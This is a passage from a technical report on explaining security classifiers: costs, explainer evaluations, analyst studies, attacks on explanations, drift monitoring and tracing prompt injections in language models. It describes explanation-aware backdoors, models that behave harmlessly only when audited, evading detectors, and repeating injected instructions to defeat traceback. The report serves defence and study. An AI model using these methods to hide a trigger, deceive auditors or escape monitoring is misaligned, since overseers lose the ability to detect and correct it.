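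Tolay's preferred rule explains every flagged flow, plus any unflagged flow whose attack probability exceeds a much lower threshold. For XGBoost, covering about 95% of missed attacks meant a threshold of 0.0065. Tolay chose the thresholds on validation data to reach a target share of missed attacks, and the shares on the test sets came out close to the targets. These are the percentages of explanations saved:

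| Classifier | Balanced, 90% target | Balanced, 95% target | Natural, 90% target | Natural, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28% | 15% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | 31% | 23% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost | 32% | 23% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The savings are small on the natural test set because only 5% of its flows are harmless, and a rule that explains nearly every attack can skip few of the rest. Harmless flows presumably far outnumber attacks on most live networks, so neither pair of columns is a good guide to what an operator would save.

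For XGBoost at the 95% target, the rule explains about 53% of harmless flows. If 1% of traffic were attacks, it would avoid an estimated 46% of explanations, but only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged flows it explained would be a missed attack. Explaining only the flagged flows would avoid 98.6% of explanations.

It is also unclear what explaining a missed attack achieves. The flow raised no alert, so nobody is looking at it, and explaining it does not create an alert. If analysts should review flows with an attack probability of 1%, lowering the alert threshold would be more direct. For most systems, explaining only the alerts seems the better default, as long as the system can still explain any other flow later.

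### Delayed, batched and cached explanations

A system that explains decisions later has to keep the records an audit would need, including each input and every old version of the model. These records take little space for Tolay's classifiers. A flow with 39 features needs 156 bytes at four bytes per feature, so a million flows take about 156 megabytes. The random forest takes 22 megabytes and XGBoost takes less than one, so an operator could keep every old version.

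If an applicant asks a lender for reasons two months after a refusal, the lender may have retrained its model by then. Explaining the new model would not accurately describe the factors that the old one scored. The lender can either keep the old model or compute the reasons when it makes the decision and store them.

Running the explainer only when somebody opens an alert also shortens the queue. If each analyst opened one alert every ten minutes, 3,600 analysts would generate six requests per second. The forest's 126 milliseconds are therefore fast enough for a security team of ordinary size, but become a problem when the system explains everything automatically.

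Batching means collecting several alerts and explaining them together. It does not speed up explanations for the forest, which take at least as long per flow in a large batch. For XGBoost, explaining 100 flows together took 35 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time needed to explain them one by one. At 1,000 alerts per second, a system explaining them one at a time would fall behind. Collecting 100 alerts takes a tenth of a second, so even the first alert in the batch, which waits longest, would have its explanation after about 135 milliseconds. In quiet periods a batch might take minutes to fill, so the system also needs a time limit after which it explains whatever has arrived.

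Caching stores finished explanations and reuses them for identical inputs. Tolay removed the duplicate flows from the dataset, but a live system would have to process them. About 55% of the original rows repeat an earlier row exactly, so a cache could handle those requests without any new computation. That would be a much larger saving than selective explanation achieved on the natural test set. Storing attributions for all 21 million distinct flows would take about 3.3 gigabytes. The share of repeats on another network could be much lower, and an attacker can avoid the cache by varying one feature slightly in each flow.

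The operator has to empty the cache and discard partial results whenever the classifier or the background data change. For example, Yaacov and colleagues' explainer compares a case with stored past cases and the model's predictions for them. The system can compute those predictions in advance, but they are valid only for the current model.

Reusing explanations for similar but not identical flows would let the cache answer a larger share of requests, but Tolay's stability results suggest that the resulting error would depend on the classifier. With XGBoost, changes of about 1% of the interquartile range typically replaced one of the top five features, so an analyst reading a reused explanation would often see one feature that does not belong there. With the random forest, the top five usually stayed the same. Approximate reuse would therefore be safest for the random forest, which also has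 the slowest explanations.

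## Explanations for security analysts, and attacks on them

Security analysts spend much of their time on triage, deciding which alerts deserve attention. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers did this work themselves in a security operations centre. Analysts there repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, then made a decision that required knowledge of their organisation. Existing tools handled individual look-ups but did little to assemble the evidence, so the researchers built an AI assistant that collects the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst.

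A feature attribution covers only a small part of this work. In a typical false alarm from the Tallinn alerts that Kalakoti and colleagues used, a computer looks up the address of a botnet's control server because of a security application, not an infection. An attribution might correctly show that the alert's signature raised the score, but the analyst would still have to find out what software the computer runs.

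The format of an explanation can be another obstacle. For one alert, LIME listed the condition that "SignatureIDSimilarity" was at most 0.01. That number comes from a clustering program, so an analyst cannot look it up in a log. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists such mismatches between explanations and security concepts among the most persistent barriers, along with poor integration with analysts' tools and delays during live investigations.

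*PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts using records of what each program on a computer did. In its example, a web server starts a command shell, which it has never done before, and the shell reads the file that lists the system's user accounts. An analyst can check each of these events.

### Malware and vulnerability detectors

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six explainers on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. One of the explainers, LEMNA, was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models, whereas LIME fits only one.

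To test faithfulness, the researchers removed each input's features in order of importance and tracked the network's score for its original decision. The first column below is the area under that curve, so lower is better. Sparsity is high when most attributions are close to zero. The figures are averages over the four networks:

| Explainer | Score as top features are removed | Sparsity | Top-feature overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation (CPU) |
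|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 176 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

The paper's summary gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, but that is the sum of the four times. The times for LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP exclude creating the altered inputs and running the network on them, so these methods take longer than reported.

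Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for someone without access to the network's weights. However, LIME and KernelSHAP were far less consistent than average on one Android detector, which reads up to 520,000 of a program's raw instructions. Two LIME runs shared only 4% of their top 50 features, and two KernelSHAP runs shared less than 1%. LIME used 500 altered copies per explanation, far too few to determine attributions for that many instructions.

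The explainers that query altered inputs also sometimes returned nothing useful. A few features make an Android app look malicious, while many make it look harmless, so removing features from a harmless app rarely changes the decision. If nearly every altered copy gets the same label, the regression has almost no variation to fit. For one harmless app, KernelSHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. By the researchers' criterion, this problem affected more than 65% of the apps in one dataset. An analyst investigating malware that the detector missed would probably encounter this problem, because the detector has labelled that malware harmless.

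### Intrusion detectors and real alerts

Arreche, Guntur and Roberts (2024) applied the same kind of criteria to network intrusion detection in *E-XAI*. They tested SHAP and LIME with seven types of classifier on three datasets, and concluded that both explainers need improvement before production use. Arreche and Abdallah (2025) followed up with *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, which tested integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT on neural networks. LRP did best on the most criteria, but Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three in production yet.

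The results varied greatly between datasets. One test changed the two features that the explainer ranked highest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. For port scans in the RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 dataset, the decision changed for 100% of flows with LRP and 0% with DeepLIFT. For port scans in CICIDS-2017, it changed for 0% with LRP and 98% with DeepLIFT.

Kalakoti and colleagues evaluated explanations of 2,000 alerts from their operations centre. Their neural network was correct on 99.6% of its test data. The comparison also used the five features that the centre's analysts had named as important:

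| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Maximum sensitivity | Analysts' features found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 | 1.7 |

The correlation is between the attributions of random groups of features and the change in the network's output when those features are replaced. Monotonicity measures whether adding features in order of importance has a steadily growing effect.

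The last column measures agreement with the analysts, not faithfulness. If the network relied on a spurious pattern in the dataset, a faithful explanation would score badly here. A related measure, the share of total attribution that falls on the analysts' features, is unusable because positive and negative attributions can cancel, which means dividing by a total near zero. DeepLIFT's share averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25.

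### Why the rankings conflict

Integrated gradients came first in Warnecke and colleagues' faithfulness test and last in Kalakoti and colleagues' correlation test. This is partly because the first test depends only on how well a method ranks the top features, while the correlation also depends on the sizes of the attributions. Integrated gradients came second on monotonicity, which depends more on the ranking. Kalakoti and colleagues' network also classified many alerts with almost complete confidence, so replacing a random group of features may barely change its output, which would leave the correlation mostly noise.

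The baseline probably matters too. Warnecke and colleagues removed features from the two feature-based malware detectors by setting them to zero. Zero is also a common baseline for integrated gradients, so their test may favour that explainer. For a yes-or-no feature of an Android app, zero means "absent", but Kalakoti and colleagues rescaled their features so that zero is the lowest value in the data, which for a port number or a count of alerts is just another value.

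The same name can also refer to different programs. Warnecke and colleagues use "SHAP" to mean KernelSHAP, while Kalakoti and colleagues use it to mean DeepExplainer, a SHAP program for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT. Arreche and Abdallah also ran DeepExplainer but reported the results as DeepLIFT.

This may explain why DeepLIFT was the fastest explainer in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit but by far the slowest in Arreche and Abdallah's comparison. There, it took 1,324 seconds for 10,000 CICIDS-2017 flows, while integrated gradients took 0.4 seconds. DeepExplainer took 14 times as long when the number of flows quadrupled from 2,500 to 10,000, perhaps because its background data also grew.

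Arreche and Abdallah also removed features before *training* the network, while Warnecke and colleagues removed them from the inputs of an already trained one. A retrained network can make up for a missing feature by using others that carry the same information. On CICIDS-2017, accuracy stayed the same or rose without LRP's top features. This shows that the dataset contains substitutes for those features, but it is only weak evidence of whether LRP explained the original network correctly.

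Their stability results conflict with Warnecke and colleagues' for a similar reason. When rankings were averaged over many NSL-KDD flows, the top features from SHAP and LIME were more consistent between runs than those from the three gradient-based explainers. For a single flow, however, the gradient-based explainers gave identical results in every run. Tolay points out another mismatch, between studies that perturb an input to change the classifier's decision and studies that require the decision to stay the same.

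*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found that different explainers gave conflicting explanations for most of the detectors it tested. An operator choosing an explainer would learn more from testing the exact software and settings on their own classifier than from any of these rankings.

### Do explanations help people decide?

Very few studies compare decisions with and without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) made this comparison with professional fraud analysts reviewing online purchases. It modified an earlier experiment to make it more like the analysts' real work, and found no evidence that adding any of three popular explainers was better than showing only the data and the model's score. One analyst said the explanations could point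 to data worth a closer look. Another double-checked them, and expected to work faster only after coming to trust them.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four per style:

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Self-reported workload (0–100) |
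|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The study had no condition without explanations, so the confidence bar alone is the closest to a baseline. Accuracy was 17 points higher when optional reasons were added to the bar, and participants took less than a second longer, but each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. A language model wrote the reasons as short texts following a fixed template, so the experiment tested how to present an explanation, not whether an explainer such as SHAP produces a useful one. Inexperienced participants sometimes accepted the reasons uncritically, which would be a bigger problem if the reasons were unreliable.

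*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) tested an assistant that selects which features of an alert to show and presents SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people without security experience were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster with the assistant than when they saw every feature. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the SHAP values, so the gain may come from having less to read.

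Evidence about preferences is easier to collect. PROVEX's developers report that colleagues found its explanations helpful. The 2026 survey describes a system that adds network details to a language model's prompt. Analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and more useful than the model's ordinary ones. People can prefer an explanation without making better decisions with it, so these results do not show that explanations make analysts more accurate or faster.

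### Attackers who control the input

Security tools have to explain inputs that attackers chose. An attacker may leave an alert in place and change only its explanation. If an alarm reports the larger of two readings, packet rate and packet size, a tiny change when they are nearly equal can shift the whole gradient attribution from packet rate to packet size. An analyst who knows that nightly backups send large packets might then dismiss the alert.

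A joint attack targets both the prediction and the explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced one for image classifiers. As Warnecke and colleagues summarise it, the attack searches for a small change that makes the network choose the wrong class while keeping the explanation very close to the original. A reviewer checking for manipulated images by looking for odd explanations would see nothing unusual.

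This threat is narrower in a system that explains only its alerts. Malware that the classifier labels harmless raises no alert, so the attacker has no explanation to disguise. The joint attack matters more when someone also reviews explanations for software labeled harmless, or when the attacker wants a serious alert to look like a minor one.

Warnecke and colleagues also note that the attacker needs the network's parameters, which are hard to obtain in practice. They add that an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly but can only flip a yes-or-no feature, and that changes to program code may break the program. They conclude that existing attacks would need more work to apply to such data, but also that none of the six explainers is robust.

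Smoothing the explanation or training the classifier for stable attributions makes these attacks harder, as earlier sections describe. Another defence is to run several explainers, since an attack designed for one may not fool another. Explainers often disagree even without an attack, so an operator would first need to measure how much they disagree on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can also try to slow the explainer down. LEMNA took about an hour on the largest Android app in Warnecke and colleagues' data. Switching to the plain gradient after a time limit prevents one large file from holding up the queue.

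### Tampered models

Someone who controls training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. A saliency map can expose an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the trigger. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) removed this clue by training the model to produce a chosen explanation as well as a chosen prediction when the trigger is present. The explanation can look normal, or it can point to an irrelevant part of the input, which they call a red herring. They demonstrated the attack on image classifiers and the red-herring version on a malware classifier.

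A backdoor reuses the same trigger, so it avoids the new search that a joint attack on the input requires each time. But the attacker has to influence how the model trains, for example by supplying a trained model for others to download. The attack depends on rewarding the desired explanations during training, so someone who can only add examples to the training data has less control.

This attack is designed to evade defences that look for triggers by inspecting explanations. An operator's better options are to check where the model came from, train it in-house, or test its behaviour without using explanations. An explainer that the attacker did not anticipate might also reveal the trigger.

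### Operators with something to hide

The operator of a model may also want to mislead an auditor. In the best-known example, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly on the queries of LIME and SHAP. Arreche and Abdallah adapted this attack to neural networks for intrusion detection. On NSL-KDD, LRP ranked the biased feature among its top three for fewer than 10% of flows. However, Arreche and Abdallah trained the deceptive network on all the features plus a random one, so it may have used the biased feature less than intended, and the low figure does not prove that LRP was fooled.

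An operator can deceive people without a special model by choosing the explainer after seeing the results. When the alarm's two readings are nearly tied, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the higher one, while Shapley values divide it almost equally. The operator can truthfully report either result, and so can pick the more convenient one every time. Fixing the explainer, baseline and random seed in advance prevents this.

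Auditors also need to know that the model they are examining is the one that made the decisions. They can rerun a sample of logged decisions and check that the results match. This check is only as trustworthy as the logs, which the operator usually supplies.

### What explanations give away

An accurate explanation can reveal more than its publisher intended. The lender in the earlier example approves a loan if $2a + b \ge 10$. An applicant at $(3, 2)$, who knows that the model is linear and that distance is Euclidean, learns that the nearest counterfactual is $(3.8, 2.4)$. The change is $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so with weights of 2 and 1 the threshold is $2 \times 3.8 + 2.4 = 10$. The applicant has worked out the whole rule from a single explanation.

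Gradients can also reveal the model. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proved that the number of gradient queries needed to reconstruct a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units does not depend on the number of input features. In the paper's experiments, reconstruction from gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions. Complete attributions, such as Shapley values, also reveal the model's score, because they sum to the score minus a constant. A lender that publishes all of them therefore reveals the score, even if it meant to disclose only the decision.

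Explanations can also show whether a particular record was in the training data, which would be sensitive if, for example, every training record came from a patient with a certain disease. Models are often more confident about inputs they were trained on. For logistic regression with weights $w$, the gradient of the probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,w$$

At $p = 0.99$ the gradient's length is $0.0099\,\|w\|$, and at $p = 0.90$ it is $0.09\,\|w\|$, about nine times as large. A very small gradient is therefore a hint that the record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) tested such inferences in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* and found that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of information about individual training records. Explanations based on influence scores leak even more directly if they show people the training examples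 themselves.

Attackers can also use explanations to learn how to avoid detection. Warnecke and colleagues found that their PDF detector relied heavily on the number of JavaScript elements, which appear in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. This finding shows developers that the detector depends on too few features, but it would help an attacker just as much, since removing or disguising the JavaScript might be enough to get past the detector. A counterfactual explanation for a flagged file is even more dangerous because it describes a version that the detector would accept.

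Operators can limit what attackers learn about the model by publishing less. A lender can name the main reasons for a refusal without giving any numbers. A counterfactual with a safety margin shows only roughly where the decision boundary is. Random noise also helps, but if each request gets fresh noise, an attacker can reduce it tenfold by averaging 100 answers. The system therefore has to return the same noisy explanation each time someone submits the same input. All of these measures also make the explanation less exact for honest users.

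Withholding explanations gives only partial protection. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of two detectors using only the originals' predictions, then explained the copies with LRP. The copies' explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the originals' for Android malware, and about 55% for PDF files. Training the copies took unlimited queries, so limiting queries protects a model even when its explanations are withheld.

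How much an explanation can safely reveal depends on who can read it. A company can show its own analysts full explanations, and the main risk is that an intruder gains access to their screens. A commercial malware scanner can safely reveal less, because an attacker can buy a copy and read its explanations.

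## Attributions as automatic monitoring signals

A system that explains hundreds of alerts a second produces far more attributions than anyone can read, but a program can monitor them for changes. If attack scores came mostly from packet rate last month and come mostly from port numbers this week, the traffic or the software that prepares it has probably changed. An engineer should investigate even if each explanation seems normal on its own.

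Monitoring attributions does not require labels. An operator often learns weeks later, or never, which flows were attacks, and so cannot calculate the classifier's accuracy on today's traffic. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) focuses on the period after a model has made its predictions and before anyone acts on them, when no labels are available.

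### Telling new explanations from old ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, use the title's term for a change in the distribution of a model's attributions. Their detector takes four steps:

1. Compute attributions for reference inputs that the developers kept out of the model's training data.
2. Compute attributions for a batch of new inputs.
3. Label the reference explanations 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second classifier on half of them to tell the two apart.
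4. Test that classifier on the other half, and raise an alarm if it does clearly better than chance.

The test statistic is the AUC, the probability that the second classifier gives a random new explanation a higher score than a random reference one. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5. If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its weights also show which features' attributions have changed.

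The AUC threshold for "clearly better" than 0.5 depends on batch size. With $n$ test explanations on each side, the AUC has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$ from chance alone. Accepting false alarms 5% of the time puts the threshold at 0.567 for 100 explanations, 0.521 for 1,000 and 0.502 for 100,000. At the largest size, a change far too small to matter will set off the alarm, so a busy system also needs a minimum AUC below which it ignores the result.

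### What the detector catches and misses

If the model and explainer stay fixed, the attributions depend only on the inputs, so they cannot shift unless the inputs do. Shapley values also sum to the score minus a constant, so any shift in the scores must appear in the attributions. Explanation monitoring can therefore catch every shift in the scores, plus those shifts in the inputs that alter how the model reaches its scores. Four cases, adapted from Mougan and colleagues' examples, show the difference:

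| Change | Each input feature monitored separately | Scores monitored | Attributions monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that the model ignores shifts | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The model adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the two features swap ranges | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The model multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$, which become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The correct answers change but the inputs do not | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

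In the third case, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples before and after raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2. Testing each feature separately detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but testing the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

The fourth case is concept shift. For example, attackers might start copying stolen files at night in transfers that look exactly like the usual backups. The flows, scores and attributions would all stay the same while the classifier missed every theft, so no monitor could detect the shift without labels.

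Two experiments compared the detector with cheaper signals. In the first, synthetic features became steadily more correlated. In the second, a growing share of the people in an income dataset came from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data. The table shows how closely each signal tracked the size of the change, as a correlation:

| Signal | Synthetic data | New group, XGBoost | New group, logistic regression |
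|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between score distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Input features tested one by one | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Explanation shift does well in every column, but the distance between score distributions does almost as well and needs no explainer. The 0.18 for the classifier trained on the inputs probably comes from using a logistic regression, which, unlike a tree ensemble, cannot detect a new correlation between features whose averages stay the same. A high value in this table shows only that a signal rises steadily, not how large it is or how often it gives false alarms. Mougan Navarro reports that when half of the new data came from an unseen group, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across 42 combinations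 of model and detector. With only 100 explanations on each side, the weaker results would go unnoticed.

The better argument for using attributions is that they help locate the change. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from California and elsewhere. California differed least from the training data and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the attributions for place of birth. An engineer can investigate that feature, whereas a shift in the model's scores does not show where to start.

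The same test can compare groups of people instead of periods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an "inspector", a classifier that predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, from the explanations alone. It can find differences even when both groups have the same approval rate, as in the second row of the first table. Ferrara regards successful prediction as proof that the model treats the groups differently. That claim is too strong if "treats differently" has its ordinary meaning, because one lending formula applied to everyone also produces different attributions if one group has higher incomes and the other has larger savings.

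### From unstable explanations to false alarms

Mougan and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME detected shifts about equally well, but LIME took far longer. At the speeds El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured for XGBoost, 10,000 explanations take about one second with standard SHAP and 15 to 21 minutes with standard LIME. Monitoring with LIME also requires attributions for every feature, because explanations that each list a different top ten are hard to compare. Mougan and colleagues add that LIME's instability can cause false alarms and missed shifts.

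Noise can hide real shifts or cause false alarms, depending on whether it is separate for each explanation or shared by the whole batch. Separate noise mostly hides real shifts. Suppose a feature's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their average rises by 0.1. The AUC from that feature can be at most 0.59. Adding sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every explanation lowers the AUC to 0.56, and the detector then needs almost three times as many explanations to detect the shift equally reliably. Separate noise causes no extra false alarms, because the reference explanations are just as noisy.

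Shared noise does cause false alarms. In a linear model with the same standard deviation of 0.3, drawing 100 background rows for the reference explanations and a different 100 for the new ones typically shifts every flow's attribution in the same direction, moving the average by about 0.04. With 10,000 flows in each batch, ordinary sampling error is only 0.004, so the detector reports a large shift even though the traffic has not changed. Using the same background rows, settings and software version for both batches avoids this. The operator also has to compute new reference explanations after retraining the classifier.

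A monitor that compares individual explanations over time is more exposed to randomness in the explanation method. In the intrusion-detection audit, standard LIME's top features overlapped so little between runs that, for some classifiers, an alarm set to go off when overlap fell below 0.5 would sound almost constantly. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, rejected LIME because they could not have told whether a changed explanation came from drift or from LIME's randomly altered copies of the input.

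Their framework raises an alarm if there is a change in the top features according to TreeSHAP, the top features of a small decision tree trained to imitate the model, the distribution of the inputs, or the model's estimated accuracy. They tested it on tree ensembles and six datasets or variants, mostly after adding artificial noise to the inputs. It raised an alarm in all 22 listed cases, including one where the model's AUC was 75.70% both before and after the noise.

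All 22 cases contained drift, so a program that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on true alarms and risk causing alert fatigue. If four independent signals each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one does so 19% of the time. The imitation tree is a particular concern because Zafar and colleagues trained a new tree on the drifted data, and small trees can change their top features just because the sample is different. Comparing two trees trained on undrifted samples would have shown how much of the apparent sensitivity came from instability.

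### Stable summaries of a changing model

Zafar and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which TreeSHAP's explanations stayed largely stable while false positives rose. When they added strong drift to age and race in a dataset on criminal reoffending, the false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was missing from the top five features both before and after the drift.

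They treat this as a limitation of local explanations, but it is at least partly due to the summary they used. Accuracy in the protected group fell by only four points while false positives nearly doubled, so the model must have been predicting reoffending much more often. The SHAP values must have shifted along with the model's scores, but a list of the five largest average attributions discards most of that information. A classifier trained on the full attributions might have caught the change, and a simple count of positive predictions would have caught it too.

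*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found similar stability in a fraud detector that flags transactions that random splits easily separate from the rest. Over four later periods, more than half of the 376 features shifted, and the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The top five features' share of the total attribution fell only from 0.18 to 0.17. That share measures how concentrated an explanation is, and it could stay the same even if the top five features were entirely different. Ozechi also found that explanations from before the drift described a retrained model less faithfully than new explanations did.

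### Variation as a sign of manipulation

A monitor can also look for deception by the model's owner. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2026), in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, propose a framework called FISCAR for exposing models like Slack and colleagues', which switch from a biased rule to a harmless one when an input looks like an explainer's query. It explains the same input repeatedly and reduces each explanation to one number:

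$$V = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \big[f(x) - v(S_m)\big]^2$$

Here $S_m$ contains the $m$ features that the explanation ranks highest, and $v(S_m)$ is the model's average score when only those features are known. In the two-feature classifier from the start of the report, ranking packet rate first gives $V = (0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$, and ranking packet size first gives $V = (0.9 - 0.2)^2 = 0.49$. An explainer that alternates between the two rankings therefore makes $V$ vary widely.

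A deceptive model adds another source of variation. Some of the explainer's mixed inputs look real enough to trigger the biased rule and others do not, so the average score jumps around with the choice of background data. FISCAR flags an input if the variance of $V$ over 20 explanations exceeds a threshold. The comparison method flags an input if the sensitive feature appears among the explanation's top three:

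| Dataset | Explainer | Deception detected by FISCAR | Deception detected by the top-three check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | LIME | 96.9% | 14.6% |
| Criminal justice | SHAP | 97.6% | 70.5% |
| German credit | LIME | 100% | 2.2% |
| German credit | SHAP | 83.9% | 25.6% |

These rates are hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues do not report how often FISCAR flagged an honest model, and a low enough threshold would flag every model. They also chose the threshold using a tenth of the test set, for which they had both an honest and a deceptive model. An auditor usually has only one model, with no honest version to compare it to. An honest model can also have a high variance if its score has sharp jumps or two features are nearly tied. However, an auditor can average the variance over many people, because the verdict is about the whole model.

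Tang and colleagues used the original attack unchanged, so their experiment does not show what an informed attacker could do. Such an attacker could make the model stricter about what it accepts as real. If nearly every mixed input gets the harmless rule, the variance falls towards that of an honest model. But the real person's score still differs consistently from the scores for the mixed inputs, so the auditor should also check the size of $V$. The attacker could also run FISCAR during development and adjust the model until it passes. An owner who hosts the model could recognise the pattern of queries from twenty explanations of one person and answer them from a stored, consistent set.

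### Tracing a language model's output to its context

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a language model that reads it follows them. The model's context, the text it receives before answering, may contain dozens of passages. After a suspicious answer, an investigator wants to know which passage caused it. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) calls methods for finding that passage traceback defences. They are feature attributions with passages as the features.

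ContextCite works much like LIME. As *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes it, the method keeps random subsets of the sources, runs the model on each subset, and records how the probability of the original output changes. It then fits a sparse linear model, whose coefficients are the attributions. With 64 subsets and two seconds per run, explaining one answer takes 128 seconds of computation, although the runs can happen in parallel. TracLLM, a later method, is designed to estimate contributions better when the context is long.

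*AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. The model already computes these weights, so the method needs far fewer runs. Its developers found it more accurate and more efficient than earlier traceback methods. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

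*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a method that works with closed models. Starting from a bad answer such as "Sydney", the method first masks that word in the highest-ranked passage containing it and reruns the model. If necessary, it then tests passages, sentences and shorter spans, halving the suspicious text each time. Narrowing 64 words to one takes six halvings. The method records every test in a log that another examiner can replay.

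A different approach is to have a language model read the record and identify what caused a failure. *TRACE* (2026) does this for AI agents, showing the model all of the agent's sources at once. It matched the accuracy of methods that examine each source separately, with one sixteenth of the model calls. But these were ordinary failures. After an injection, the investigating model also has to read the malicious text and may follow the instructions in it.

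These attributions don't show whether a passage is malicious, because the passage that contributed most to a correct answer also gets a high score. *AttnTrace* therefore ranks the passages first and then runs an injection detector on the top ones, which improved detection in long contexts. *AgentSentry* (2026) tests an agent's planned action before the agent takes it. Whenever a tool returns new text, it re-runs the agent under controlled changes to that text and to the user's request, to check whether the user's task still supports the action. With four re-runs at each of 20 tool calls, one task would need 80 extra runs.

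### When the attacker adapts the inserted text

An attacker can make traceback harder by repeating the instruction. Suppose the model follows the instruction if its input contains at least one copy. With two copies, removing either one alone doesn't change the model's behavior, so testing one passage at a time identifies neither as the cause. The alarm that reports the larger of two readings has the same problem.

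Random subsets do better, up to a point. If each passage has a 50% chance of staying in, an ordinary linear fit gives a single malicious passage a coefficient of 1. With $k$ copies, each gets $2^{-(k-1)}$:

| Copies | Coefficient of each copy | Chance that at least one of 64 subsets contains no copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Practically 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 6% |

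With ten copies, the model will usually obey the attacker in all 64 runs, so the regression has no variation to fit. Keeping only a tenth of the passages in each subset would help, since 35% of subsets would then contain no copy, but the answer might also change because useful passages are missing.

Copies affect attention-based methods too, because attention weights sum to one and are split among the copies. *AttnTrace* counters this by repeating the calculation on subsets of the context. The method in *Needle-in-RAG* masks each malicious passage it finds and starts again if the bad behaviour continues. This suits contexts with several different malicious passages, but each one adds another round.

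### Classifiers that read activations

An alternative that requires less computation is to train a small classifier on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. In the simplest version, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For 8,192 activations, this takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while a language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion to produce the token. The classifier can therefore check every token as the model generates it, and the system can stop an agent before it sends an email or deletes a file.

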